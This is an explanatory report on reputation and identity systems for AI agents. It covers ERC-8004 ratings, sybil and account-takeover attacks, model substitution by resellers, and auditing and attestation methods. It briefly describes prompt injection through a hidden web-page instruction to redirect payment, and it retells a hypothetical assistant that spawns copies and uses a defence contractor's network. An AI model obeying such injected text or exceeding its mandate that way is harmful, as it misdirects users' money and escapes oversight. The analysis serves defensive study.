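# Reputation systems for autonomous agents and how fake identities and account takeover defeat them

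## Reputation systems and what changes when the rated party is software

A reputation system collects reports of a party's past behavior and shows them to others considering dealing with it. On online marketplaces such as eBay, a buyer rates the seller after a sale, and the next buyer sees a number computed from all the ratings so far. The stored history of ratings or transactions is the record, and the number computed from it is the score. File-sharing networks have used similar systems to pick reliable peers, and mail providers have used them to filter spam.

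Since 2025 developers have been building reputation systems for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue tasks and take actions, such as paying or publishing, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent that needs a document translated may hire another agent it has never dealt with. The second agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it and controls its settings and keys, may be equally unknown. The raters can be software too. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform where agents look up the community's opinion of a data source, service or tool before using it, and afterwards submit a rating with evidence attached.

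### Information and deterrence

Reputation systems help people choose providers and give those providers a reason to behave well. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd's 2007 survey of the field treats the help with choosing as the basic idea and the incentive for good behaviour as a natural side effect. Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* adds that honest providers benefit too, because a record lets them show strangers that they are reliable.

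A reputation record informs only if the party that earned it is, in the relevant respects, the party that will do the next piece of work. It deters only if whoever decides to cheat also bears a large enough loss afterwards. *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), a paper from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives the rule of thumb that the punishment has to exceed the potential gain from cheating. A reputation system can do one of these jobs and fail at the other. For example, a trader who retires tomorrow has a long record of his skill but no reason to fear a bad review. A firm that opened this morning has no record yet but has good reason to behave.

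Reputation, the public record of a community's pooled opinion, also differs from trust, which is one party's decision to rely on another. ENISA points out that people can trust someone with a poor rating because they know something the raters do not. They can also refuse a seller with perfect marks because the sum at stake is too large. The distinction matters more when the customer is a program. An agent that hires any service scoring above 90 relies on the score alone, so anyone who can change the score can control which services it hires.

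ENISA classifies reputation as soft security. Hard security, such as a password check, keeps attackers out but offers no protection once they get past it. Soft security lets everyone in and responds when they misbehave, so the first offence usually harms somebody.

### What the systems take for granted

Marketplace ratings were developed for people and firms, and they rely on four facts about them: each is a single entity, changes slowly, cannot easily take on a new identity, and can be taken to court. These facts have exceptions (companies change hands, and people open second accounts), but they hold well enough for ratings to be useful. All four are weaker for agents. Weakening the first two mostly makes ratings less informative, while weakening the last two mostly reduces deterrence.

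A human translator with a good reputation is one person who can do one job at a time. An agent consists of model weights, which are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and a configuration, which is the set of instructions, memory, tools and permissions that turn the model into that particular agent. Both can be copied, so one operator can run a thousand copies under a single name or spread one agent over many names. An agent can end up with many names without any intent to deceive. In *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, a developer complains that a single agent has three identity numbers and three separate scores because it runs on three blockchains, with nothing on any of them to prove that the three belong together. A dishonest operator could use the same separation to keep bad ratings away from a good name.

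A firm replaces its staff over years, and its customers tend to notice, but an operator can replace the model underneath an agent in minutes without changing the agent's name. As Singh (2026) writes in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide for the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, "Last month's feedback describes last month's agent." A rating can still be a fair estimate of average performance when individual results vary, as a plumber's do from day to day. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on an Ethereum forum therefore seems to go too far in objecting that buyers would come to see the ratings as flawed because an agent's outputs never match its earlier ones. Past ratings become a poor guide when the average itself changes, which can happen overnight with an update.

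The difference in cost between people and software agents is greatest when they create new identities. Someone who reopens a shop under another name has to pay for registration and premises, then wait for customers. On an open network, an agent's identity depends on a credential (a key, token or certificate that proves control of an account), and software can generate thousands of keys.

A cheated customer of an ordinary firm can sue, so a bad score is rarely the only thing the firm has to fear. In principle, a customer cheated by a software agent can sue too, because, as *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) observes, the legal principal remains a person or an institution even when software does the acting. In practice, responsibility runs through a chain of suppliers. An institution relies on an agent, which relies on a model provider, a data service, a wallet operator and perhaps another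 agent. Regulated finance requires counterparties to pass identity checks before they trade, but decentralised finance, the part of the crypto economy that runs on public ledgers, lets a software-controlled address trade without them. A victim there may have an address but nobody to sue, in which case a bad score is the main deterrent.

### How attackers defeat a record

Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party controls and presents as independent. For example, a restaurant owner could use forty names to post glowing reviews of their own restaurant, or use the same names to post bad reviews of a competitor. A sybil farm is an operation that creates and runs such identities in bulk, for its own use or for sale.

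In an account takeover, an outsider gains control of an existing identity and its record. A thief who tricks a well-rated seller into revealing a password can list phones that do not exist, collect payments for a weekend from buyers who checked the seller's rating, and disappear. Raters' accounts are also worth stealing, because a thief can use them to post ratings that appear to come from established customers. A similar attack is hijacking by content, also called prompt injection, in which text or data that an agent reads makes it serve someone else. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to send a payment to a new address. The attacker does not need to obtain a password or key, and the agent's credentials remain valid.

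Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. For example, a seller who takes payment for thirty laptops and ships none can close the account and open another the next day with a blank history. The obvious remedy is to treat every newcomer with suspicion, but this penalizes honest newcomers too.

Reputation farming is building a good record over time in order to exploit or sell it. For example, a seller ships cheap phone cases promptly for a year, then lists expensive cameras and keeps the money without shipping them. Every rating in that record may be genuine, so a filter for fake reviews won't flag it.

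### ERC-8004, a public registry of agents

The largest live attempt at reputation for agents is ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and no single party controls. Small programs called contracts run on it under fixed rules, and ERC-8004 specifies contracts that hold agents' identities, feedback about them, and independent checks of their work. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025 so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without an existing relationship. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates the standard's launch on Ethereum's main network to 29 January 2026. By about the end of November, the data firm ASPERN had counted about 2.36 million registrations across Ethereum-compatible networks, though Xiong and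 colleagues had found in the spring that most registrations were placeholders with no working agent behind them. The standard is formally still a draft.

To register an agent, the operator calls a function named "register", and the contract creates a token with the next free number. The token is an NFT, so its owner can transfer or sell it. The number, together with the network and the registry's address, identifies the agent worldwide. The token points to a registration file, usually stored elsewhere, that contains the agent's name, a description and the addresses at which other software can reach it. A separate field holds the address of the wallet that receives the agent's payments. This is initially the owner's own address, and changing it requires a signature from the new wallet. When the token changes hands, the contract clears this field but leaves the ratings in place. Registration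 doesn't establish that the agent works, and GOAT Network's developer guide, *ERC-8004 for Agents*, advises treating it as a way to make an agent discoverable, not as automatic trust.

*Posting feedback.* A reviewer calls "giveFeedback" with the agent's number, a positive or negative whole number, a count of decimal places, and up to two free-text tags that name what the number measures. The reviewer can add a link to a longer file and a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals whether anyone has altered the file since. The examples in ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* show how much the format can hold:

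| What the reviewer reports | Stored number | Decimal places |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 87 out of 100 | 87 | 0 |
| Uptime of 99.77% | 9977 | 2 |
| Trading yield of −3.2% | −32 | 1 |

Catalogues that show stars can convert them. The scheme in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* stores one star as 20 and two stars as 40.

The contract lets anyone review an agent except its owner and approved operators. Reviewers don't have to prove that they used the agent. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, they also don't need a minimum wallet age or a stake, which is a deposit they would forfeit for proven misconduct. Reviewers can revoke their own entries, which the contract marks as revoked but doesn't delete. Anyone can attach a response to an entry, for instance to show that the customer got a refund.

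Earlier drafts put more restrictions on who could leave feedback. In the first, the ledger recorded only the rated agent's permission for a particular client to comment, and the client kept the ratings in its own file. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site moved the ratings onto the ledger as scores from 0 to 100, but the agent still had to sign an authorisation when it accepted a task, and the contract refused feedback without one. This kept strangers out, but it also gave the agent some control over who could rate it. It did little against an operator who authorised a set of wallets that were secretly its own, and sybil attacks remained possible, according to the draft's security notes. The deployed rules don't require the agent's permission or limit scores to a fixed range.

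*Reading a summary.* There is no official score. A reader calls "getSummary" with the agent's number, a list of reviewers and, if wanted, tags to filter by. The contract returns the number of matching entries that nobody has revoked and their plain average. With n such entries, each a stored number v with d decimal places, the result is

S = (1/n) × Σ (v / 10^d)

If five reviewers give an agent scores of 100, 100, 90, 90 and 20, a reader who lists all five gets an average of 80, and a reader who leaves out the last gets 95. Both are correct outputs of the same function. The contract rejects an empty list because fake identities (sybils) could easily distort an average over all reviewers, so the reader has to decide whose opinion counts before seeing a number. The designers expected other services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these did not yet exist. This leaves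 a newcomer with a list of unfamiliar addresses and no good way to choose among them.

*Requesting validation.* For work where an opinion is not enough, the design lets an agent's owner or operator name a validator and post a link to the work with its hash. Only that validator can respond, with a number from 0 to 100 and, optionally, evidence. The validator might repeat the task with a stake at risk, check an attestation (a signed statement, sometimes produced by secure hardware, about who runs a system or what software it runs), or use a cryptographic proof that a specific model produced the output. Validation is not in service. The developers withdrew it to rework it, and Singh reported in September 2026 that the official main-network deployment included only the identity and feedback registries.

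Payments run over a separate protocol, x402. A server answers a request with the web's "402 Payment Required" code and payment instructions, and the agent pays and resends the request (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). A reviewer can cite that payment in the feedback file as proof of purchase, but the registry neither requires nor checks this proof.

### An example: the translation agent

A hypothetical two-person company runs an agent that translates commercial contracts between Portuguese and English. The company rents the underlying model from a large AI developer and supplies the configuration: a page of instructions, a glossary that has grown with each job, a tool for looking up legal terms, and permission to spend up to $20 a day on reference material. The agent has one ERC-8004 token, and a single key on the company's server controls it. Customers pay about $4 a document over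 x402.

In ten months the translation agent has collected 2,000 good ratings from real customers, 1,600 of them five stars and 400 four stars. The system stores five stars as 100 and four as 80, so the average is 96. A law firm's purchasing agent, which has never used the service, now needs a sixty-page contract translated by Friday. It hires any translator that scores above 90 on at least 500 ratings, so it sends the contract to the translation agent. None of the 2,000 entries records which model did the work or who held the key at the time.

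## What a rating can be attached to: model weights, configuration, operator or credential

The translation agent's 2,000 ratings could describe the model weights the company rents, the configuration it wrote, the company itself, or the key that controls the agent's token. The rated entity is whichever one a reader takes the score to describe. With a human translator the choice hardly matters, because one person has the skill, sets the working habits, is liable for damages and signs the invoice. With an agent, any of the four can change while the other three stay the same.

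Three tests help to compare the things a rating can be attached to. An entity passes the prediction test if its past behaviour is a guide to its future behaviour, the sanction test if someone can make it bear a loss for misconduct, and the verification test if a counterparty can check that it is the entity that earned the record. Prediction affects how well a score informs counterparties, and sanction affects how well it deters misconduct. If the entity fails the verification test, an impostor can use its record, and the score does neither reliably.

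| Rated entity | Does its past predict its future? | Can anyone sanction it? | Can a remote buyer verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | General ability, yes; one agent's conduct, poorly | No | With difficulty |
| Configuration | Yes, until someone edits it | No | Partly, if the operator cooperates |
| Operator | Honesty and care, yes; skill at a new task, less so | Yes, if someone can find it | Often not |
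| Credential | No | Only by revoking it | Easily |

### Model weights

Some behaviour comes from the weights. If a model confuses two terms of Portuguese contract law, it will tend to do so for every operator that rents it, and a record pooled across those operators could soon cover millions of jobs. But the same weights behave differently under different instructions, since one operator may tell the model to flag every doubtful clause while another tells it to guess. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, count two deployments of the same weights as one identity at the level of the model, even if they behave differently in use. A score at that level therefore averages results from careful and careless operators.

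Weights also cannot be deterred by the threat of a poor rating. A developer can withdraw a model after complaints, but this hurts honest operators along with dishonest ones, and anyone with a copy of published weights can keep running them. Poor ratings may reduce the developer's sales, which gives it a reason to fix faults in the model, but it has little control over the instructions its customers write.

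A remote buyer receives only text, so it is hard to verify which model produced it. The translation company has the same problem with its own supplier. A supplier can save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantised one (a copy that stores the weights at lower numerical precision). A busy supplier may also reroute requests to balance the load.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) looked for such substitutions among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. It tested 24 endpoints from three resellers with a fingerprinting method, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more gave answers well away from the official model's. On a medical exam benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The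 drop could have causes other than a swapped model, and the paper treats a fingerprint match as evidence, not proof. Whatever the cause, a customer who rated "Gemini 2.5 Flash" after using one of these services would not have been rating the model as Google serves it.

### Auditing a model through its answers

The simplest audit is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually gave the name of their family and developer, but reported their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Instructing a model to claim another identity often changed its answer. Classifiers trained to tell a model's writing from that of its quantised copy did no better than chance. Benchmarks were little help either, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on one test of general knowledge and its quantised copy scored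 77.8%. A dishonest supplier can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

A supplier can make detection even harder by answering most queries with the advertised model and a few with a cheap one. One standard test measures how far the distribution of a batch of the supplier's answers differs from that of a batch from a trusted copy. Cai and colleagues found that when a fifth of the answers came from the cheap model, this test detected the substitution no more often than chance.

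*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, handles mixing better because it looks for individual answers that don't fit. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how probable it makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in the supplier's answer. The surprisal s of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. For each answer the auditor computes

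z = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ σ²)

where H is the surprisal that the model would produce on average at that point, σ² is its variance, and both sums run over all tokens in the answer. An answer that the claimed model wrote should score near zero. An answer from another model tends to score higher, because it contains tokens that the claimed model would rarely choose in that context.

Honest suppliers complicate this by using different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. These settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, whereas substituting another model for some of the answers leaves a few outliers. The auditor therefore picks the single temperature at which the batch's scores sum closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the claimed model under a range of legitimate settings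 to see how many outliers an honest supplier could produce.

The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared honest. When a supplier substituted 10% of its answers, an audit of 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in fees, caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In the three settings with weaker results, the supplier replaced Qwen3.8-27B with its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. In one of these, the audit almost never caught the supplier, and doubling the number of requests did not help. The method is good at catching crude fraud but much less reliable at telling neighbouring releases apart.

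It also requires a copy of the claimed model, which customers of proprietary models don't have, so they need the supplier's cooperation. *DiFR* (2025) has the supplier share the random seed it used to sample tokens, so that a trusted copy of the model should choose almost the same ones. This distinguished a model from its 4-bit quantised version almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An auditor could hold the trusted copy if the developer agreed to give them access.

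*IMMACULATE* (2026) avoids disclosing the weights by using verifiable computation, in which the supplier produces evidence that it ran a calculation correctly. Producing this evidence for every answer would cost too much, so the method audits a sample. This works because cheating on a handful of requests saves almost no money, and a supplier that cheats often enough to profit will be easy to catch. If a supplier substitutes one answer in ten, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one substituted answer.

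### Hardware attestation

An attestation gets its evidence from the machine that runs the software. The machine needs a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how a deployed agent can use one:

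1. The operator loads a program with public source code into the isolated area, and the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. When a customer sends a request, the program produces an answer and computes a second hash, over the request and the answer together.
3. The hardware signs a document containing both hashes, with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer or cloud provider.
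4. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with a hash of the public source code, and checks that the second hash fits the request it sent and the answer it received.

Jin and colleagues applied this to a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's output for unsafe or false statements. The customer's checks caught every attempt they made to alter the guardrail's code, the signed document and the answer. Running inside the isolated area made the agent 25 to 38% slower. The server cost about 18 times as much as a basic one, but only 19 cents an hour.

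Attesting the weights as well requires the protected area to include the graphics processor that runs the model, and Nvidia's recent chips allow this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a customer verifies one signed report for the main processor's software and another for the graphics processor. Cai and colleagues measured a 3% loss of throughput from this protection on a small model serving 64 requests at once, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead for a 70-billion-parameter model near zero.

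Adoption is the larger obstacle, because every supplier in the chain must take part. The guardrail program in Jin and colleagues' experiment called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the network, so the attestation covered the code that made the call but could not show which weights produced the response. The translation company would have the same problem with its rented model. The host must also be trustworthy, because these chips are not built to withstand attacks by someone with physical access. According to *πCreds* (2026), researchers have shown that such a person can extract the signing keys, after which an attestation no longer guarantees anything.

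Even a sound attestation shows only which software is running, not how well it behaves. One of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest operator could study its public code for ways past it. Attestation and reputation therefore complement each other, because a record shows how the software behaved last month and an attestation can show that the same software is still running.

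### Configuration

Configuration accounts for much of the difference between agents that rent the same model. The translation agent's glossary determines how it translates legal terms, its tools determine which sources it can consult, and its permissions limit what it can spend. Ratings of a configuration should predict the agent's performance on the next job well as long as the configuration stays the same. But the glossary grows with every job, and the company can rewrite the instructions at any time. If each edit created a new rated entity, the agent would have to start a new record at least once a day.

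*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) offers a rule for when a changed agent is still the same one. It defines the persistent agent as P = (I, M, B), where I is a file describing the agent's identity, M is its private memory and unfinished work, and B is its "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the host computer and the chat accounts through which people reach the agent can all be replaced. When the agent moves to a new model or machine, the identity file and the body must keep their version numbers, and the memory may grow but must not be reset. Changes to the identity or the body need separate authorisation and leave a version history.

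Zhao and Zhao start from the premise that a user will treat an assistant as the same one after it moves from a laptop to a server, gets a new model and picks up yesterday's task from yesterday's notes. They moved a working agent between hosts and from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its memory and its list of past tasks. They claim only this mechanical continuity, and say the tests don't establish that the agent behaves the same way after a move.

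That gap matters more to a stranger than to the agent's user. The law firm has no shared history with the translation agent to preserve, and wants to know whether the next translation will be as good as the last. An unchanged identity file doesn't even determine how an agent describes itself. In a companion benchmark, *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), Zhao and Zhao gave agents a file naming the earlier agent from which each descended. The agents gave the right name in all 48 cases when asked directly, but mentioned it in one of 48 when asked more openly who they were and where they came from.

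Verifying a configuration is more promising than penalising it, because nobody can fine a configuration and an operator can replace one by editing a file. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's model, tools and a hash of its instructions with approved versions just before each run, and blocks the run if anything differs. The design has only been simulated within one process, and it does not recheck agents in other organisations that a request reaches later. To verify the configuration, an outside party would need a signed attestation of the model, tools and instruction hash.

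A hash lets the translation company prove that its instructions are unchanged without revealing them, which protects its trade secrets. But correcting a comma changes the hash as completely as adding an instruction to overcharge customers, so the buyer learns only that something changed and has to ask the operator what it was.

### Operator

The operator is the only one of the four that the law can readily sanction. A company can pay damages, lose a licence or go bankrupt, and its owners usually want to avoid all three. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework specifically for autonomous agents, so claims have to rely on ordinary law.

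An operator's record also helps predict how its future agents will behave, since honesty and care tend to carry over from one product to the next, though skill carries over less well. Suppose the translation company launches a second agent that prepares tax returns, and its first 50 customers rate it 20 out of 100. If the company has one pooled score, the 2,000 translation ratings outweigh the new ones and the score falls only from 96 to about 94, so a buyer looking for a tax adviser would still see an excellent rating. With separate scores for each agent, the buyer would see the 20, but the company could drop the tax agent and try again under another name.

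Many operators are also hard to identify. Of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues found in use by researchers, 15 belonged to individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity, and only one had a valid company registration. Most of the operators stayed anonymous even though the services had paying customers and appeared in 187 academic papers. Four of the services had closed by the time the study came out.

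### Credential

Credentials are the easiest to verify. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) explains one form that developers propose for agents, the decentralised identifier. The holder generates the identifier from a public key without a central registrar. The identifier leads to a document listing the holder's public keys and the addresses where other software can reach the holder. To prove control, the holder signs a message with the matching private key, and anyone can check the signature. Ramil and colleagues prefer this to ordinary accounts because no single registrar serves all the platforms where agents appear, and operators create and retire agents too fast for central registration.

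A decentralised identifier can come with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about its holder. An auditor could sign a statement that a certain company runs the translation agent, and the agent could present it to the law firm. The law firm would need to trust the auditor but would not have to contact it before every purchase.

The signature proves only that the signer controls a key, not that the signer behaves well. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid identifier while running a compromised model. The key also remains valid if a thief is using it, or if the contract that the agent is translating contains a hidden instruction. It may not even identify a single agent, since 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite.

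Because new keys are so easy to create, a holder whose credential is revoked mainly loses the record attached to it and any stake. ERC-8004 attaches its ratings to a token that a key controls, so in effect it rates the credential. Of the four, the credential is the easiest for buyers to verify but the least useful for predicting how an agent will behave.

### Thin and thick identity

Legal scholars face a similar problem when they ask who should answer for harm that AI systems cause. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because some of this software has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents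 no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of identifying AI systems into two parts. Thin identity links each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must link transactions to identified customers. Thick identity sorts AI systems into distinct, lasting actors, each with a coherent set of goals.

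Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity, which ties an agent to a responsible human, will often fall short. That human may be abroad, unable to pay or impossible to find. Even a careful human who can pay can't foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes, and constant supervision would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A shop can be liable for what its employees do, but the law also punishes an employee who commits murder, because the employee is best placed to prevent it. They think sanctions on AI agents could work in the same way. Because an agent that pursues goals adapts to obstacles, it should avoid conduct that would deprive it of the means to reach those goals, whether or not it is conscious.

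A sanction works only if it reaches the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither. By the same reasoning, a thousand copies of an agent working towards one goal should count as a single actor, while two copies with opposed goals should count as two, even though their weights are identical.

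Whether today's agents need thick identity depends on whether they have goals that outlast a task. Other scholars, including Desai and Riedl, would leave responsibility with people and the firms that deploy agents. That seems right for the translation agent, which handles each contract separately. A lower score next month would reduce the company's income but wouldn't interfere with any goal of the model's. The case for thick identity is stronger for an agent that runs for months and manages its own budget. Arbel and colleagues would give such systems a legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, with assets that a court could seize.

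Reputation is a more modest use for thick identity, and it doesn't depend on punishing software. A buyer still has to know which agent earned a record, even when the company behind that agent bears any penalty.

### IDs for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one message history. The ID contains a unique identifier and a set of attributes, such as past incidents, safety test results, the instructions the instance received, and the instance that created it. A record of which instance created each agent would have helped in the case of the home internet connection, because investigators could have traced each short-lived agent back to its parent.

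Chan and colleagues compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which links one aircraft to its own maintenance history and to information about others of its type. An instance may last only minutes, too short to build a reputation, but its ID is useful because it links an incident to larger groups. If the translation agent drops a liability clause from a contract, an incident database could list the error under that single job, all jobs with the same instructions, that version of the model, or every version of it. A reader could then see whether the error recurs with the same glossary or with the same model.

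A buyer can rely on an ID only if it arrives unaltered, its named author really wrote it, it belongs to the instance that presents it, and the buyer trusts the author. Encrypted connections protect the ID from alteration in transit, and digital signatures verify who wrote it. To tie the ID to the right instance, existing standards can bind it to a particular piece of output, so that nobody can attach it to another system's work. No technique guarantees that the author is trustworthy, and an operator who writes its own agents' IDs can leave out incidents that reflect badly on them.

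IDs could also expose private information, including who is using an agent and for what. Chan and colleagues suggest disclosing different attributes to different parties. A buyer might learn that an agent's instructions contain nothing meant to disable its safety rules, without seeing the instructions. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people. For example, a payment service could still serve agents without IDs but limit how fast they can make requests.

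### Records that name several entities

Weights, configuration, operator and credential fail different tests, which is the main argument for a record that names all four. Ramil and colleagues propose a four-layer record called ABCD: an algorithmic fingerprint of the model, a behavioural fingerprint of how it performs, a cryptographic identity, and a delegation that ties the agent to a responsible human. The layers can be checked against one another. For example, a dishonest operator could earn a good reputation under a valid identifier and then secretly swap the model, but the new model's behaviour might no longer match the behavioural fingerprint. Ramil and colleagues leave out trusted hardware so that their design can work on ordinary machines. The design therefore relies more on the behavioural check, and *API-TAIL* had trouble with neighbouring releases, which suggests that such a check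 will miss subtle swaps.

For the translation agent, a composite entry for one job might look like this:

| Entity | What the entry names | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model and version | Attestation from the model's supplier |
| Configuration | Version number and hash of instructions, glossary and tools | Attestation from the company's server |
| Operator | Registered company | Signed statement from an auditor |
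| Credential | Public key | Signature on the job |

Each entry should also state whether anyone has made these checks. Otherwise an operator could name a prestigious model, answer with a cheap one, and gain some of the prestigious model's reputation. The company may have reasons to withhold some details, such as the name of its supplier, and buyers would then have to decide how much less to trust the record. Incompatible formats are another practical obstacle. Otsuka and colleagues found that current products issue and check agents' credentials in incompatible ways, and that no single standard covers an agent's identity from registration to retirement.

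Naming more entities also divides the ratings into smaller groups. Suppose the translation company sends documents of more than forty pages to a larger model, and only 150 of its 2,000 jobs were that long. The law firm, with its sixty-page contract, can use all 2,000 ratings to judge whether the company is honest, but only 150 to judge the model that will do the work. Those 150 are enough to estimate the average score, since the margin of error is little more than one point if they vary as much as the rest. But they are weaker evidence about rare disasters. If none of n independent jobs went badly wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.15% for 2,000 jobs and 2% for 150. If the law firm applied its minimum of 500 ratings to the larger model alone, it could not hire the translation agent.

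## How ratings are collected and combined into a score

The law firm asks for at least 500 ratings because a perfect average can come from only three. A buyer with such a rule also needs to know who could submit the ratings and how the system combined them into a score.

eBay changed its rules on who may rate early on. When it introduced feedback in 1996, any member could rate any other, whether or not they had traded. By 2000 only the buyer and seller in a completed sale could do so, as Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) recount in *Engineering Trust*. Each could rate the other positive, neutral or negative and add a short comment. A member's score was the number of different people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones, so a friend who bought twenty items could add only one point.

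ERC-8004 accepts reviews from strangers, which makes it closer to the 1996 rules. A cautious reader can ignore reviews that don't cite a payment. This filters out casual abuse, but an operator can still use other accounts to pay for its own service and review it.

### The beta score

A plain average treats one perfect rating like a thousand. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, correct for this with some basic statistics. Suppose an agent does each job well with a fixed but unknown probability p. Before seeing any ratings, treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r good and s bad ratings, the probability density of p is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s, which is a beta distribution. The score is its mean:

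score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

One way to score an agent is to add one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad rating to its record, then take the share that is good. An agent with 98 good ratings and 2 bad ones scores 99/102, or 0.971. An agent with only 3 ratings, all good, scores 4/5, or 0.80.

| Good ratings | Bad ratings | Share good | Beta score | Standard deviation of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
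| 0 | 0 | none yet | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 98 | 2 | 98% | 0.971 | 0.02 |

The second and third agents have the same score, but eight ratings are better evidence than three. The standard deviation, which indicates how far the true probability might lie from the score, is smaller for the agent with eight ratings. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell the two apart. Nine perfect ratings are also enough to raise an agent's score above 0.90, so the law firm would still need its minimum of 500, or some other allowance for uncertainty.

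Jøsang and Ismail also allow a rating to be partly good and partly bad. If four stars, stored as 80, counts as 0.8 of a good rating and 0.2 of a bad one, the translation agent has 1,920 good ratings and 80 bad ones. Its score is 1,921/2,002, or 0.96. The two imaginary ratings barely change the score because the record is so long.

Ratings can also have different weights, for example according to the value of the sale. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good records, built through honest sales and by praising each other. If each cheap sale had counted as a hundredth of a rating, fifty of them would have raised a seller's beta score only from 0.50 to 0.60. Jøsang and Ismail also give more weight to raters with good reputations, but this requires a way to rate the raters.

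### How quickly old ratings should fade

The beta model assumes that p never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of every earlier rating each time a new one arrives. A factor of 1 keeps all ratings at full weight, and a factor of 0 discards all but the latest. They suggest choosing the factor based on how fast the rated party is likely to change.

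The fading average applies the same idea to a single stored number:

new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × latest rating

The weight of the latest rating is w, also between 0 and 1. A rating from k jobs ago has a weight of w × (1 − w)^k. This weight halves about every seven jobs when w = 0.1 and about every 69 jobs when w = 0.01.

Suppose the translation company switches to a cheaper model, and customers who used to give 96 on average now give 60. The table shows how many of these new ratings it takes to bring the score below 90. It also shows how far a single mistaken rating of 0 would have lowered the original score of 96.

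| Method | New ratings before the score falls below 90 | Points lost to one mistaken 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, starting from 2,000 ratings | 401 | 0.05 |
| Fading average, w = 0.01 | 19 | 0.96 |
| Fading average, w = 0.1 | 2 | 9.6 |

A large w exposes the cheaper model sooner, but it also makes the score fluctuate more when quality hasn't changed. If ratings vary independently, a fading average is about as steady as a plain average of (2 − w)/w ratings, which is 19 for w = 0.1 and 199 for w = 0.01. The best w depends on how often quality changes and how noisy individual ratings are. A large w also helps an agent recover from misconduct, because bad ratings fade as quickly as good ones.

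No constant w is ideal for an agent whose quality stays steady for months and then changes with an update. A system that is notified of updates could raise w for the next few dozen jobs, then lower it again. ERC-8004's built-in summary is a plain average, so anyone who wants older ratings to count less has to calculate the score separately.

### How informative marketplace ratings are

These formulas produce reliable scores only if the ratings are reliable. Most of the evidence on how people rate, and how buyers respond, comes from eBay and similar marketplaces.

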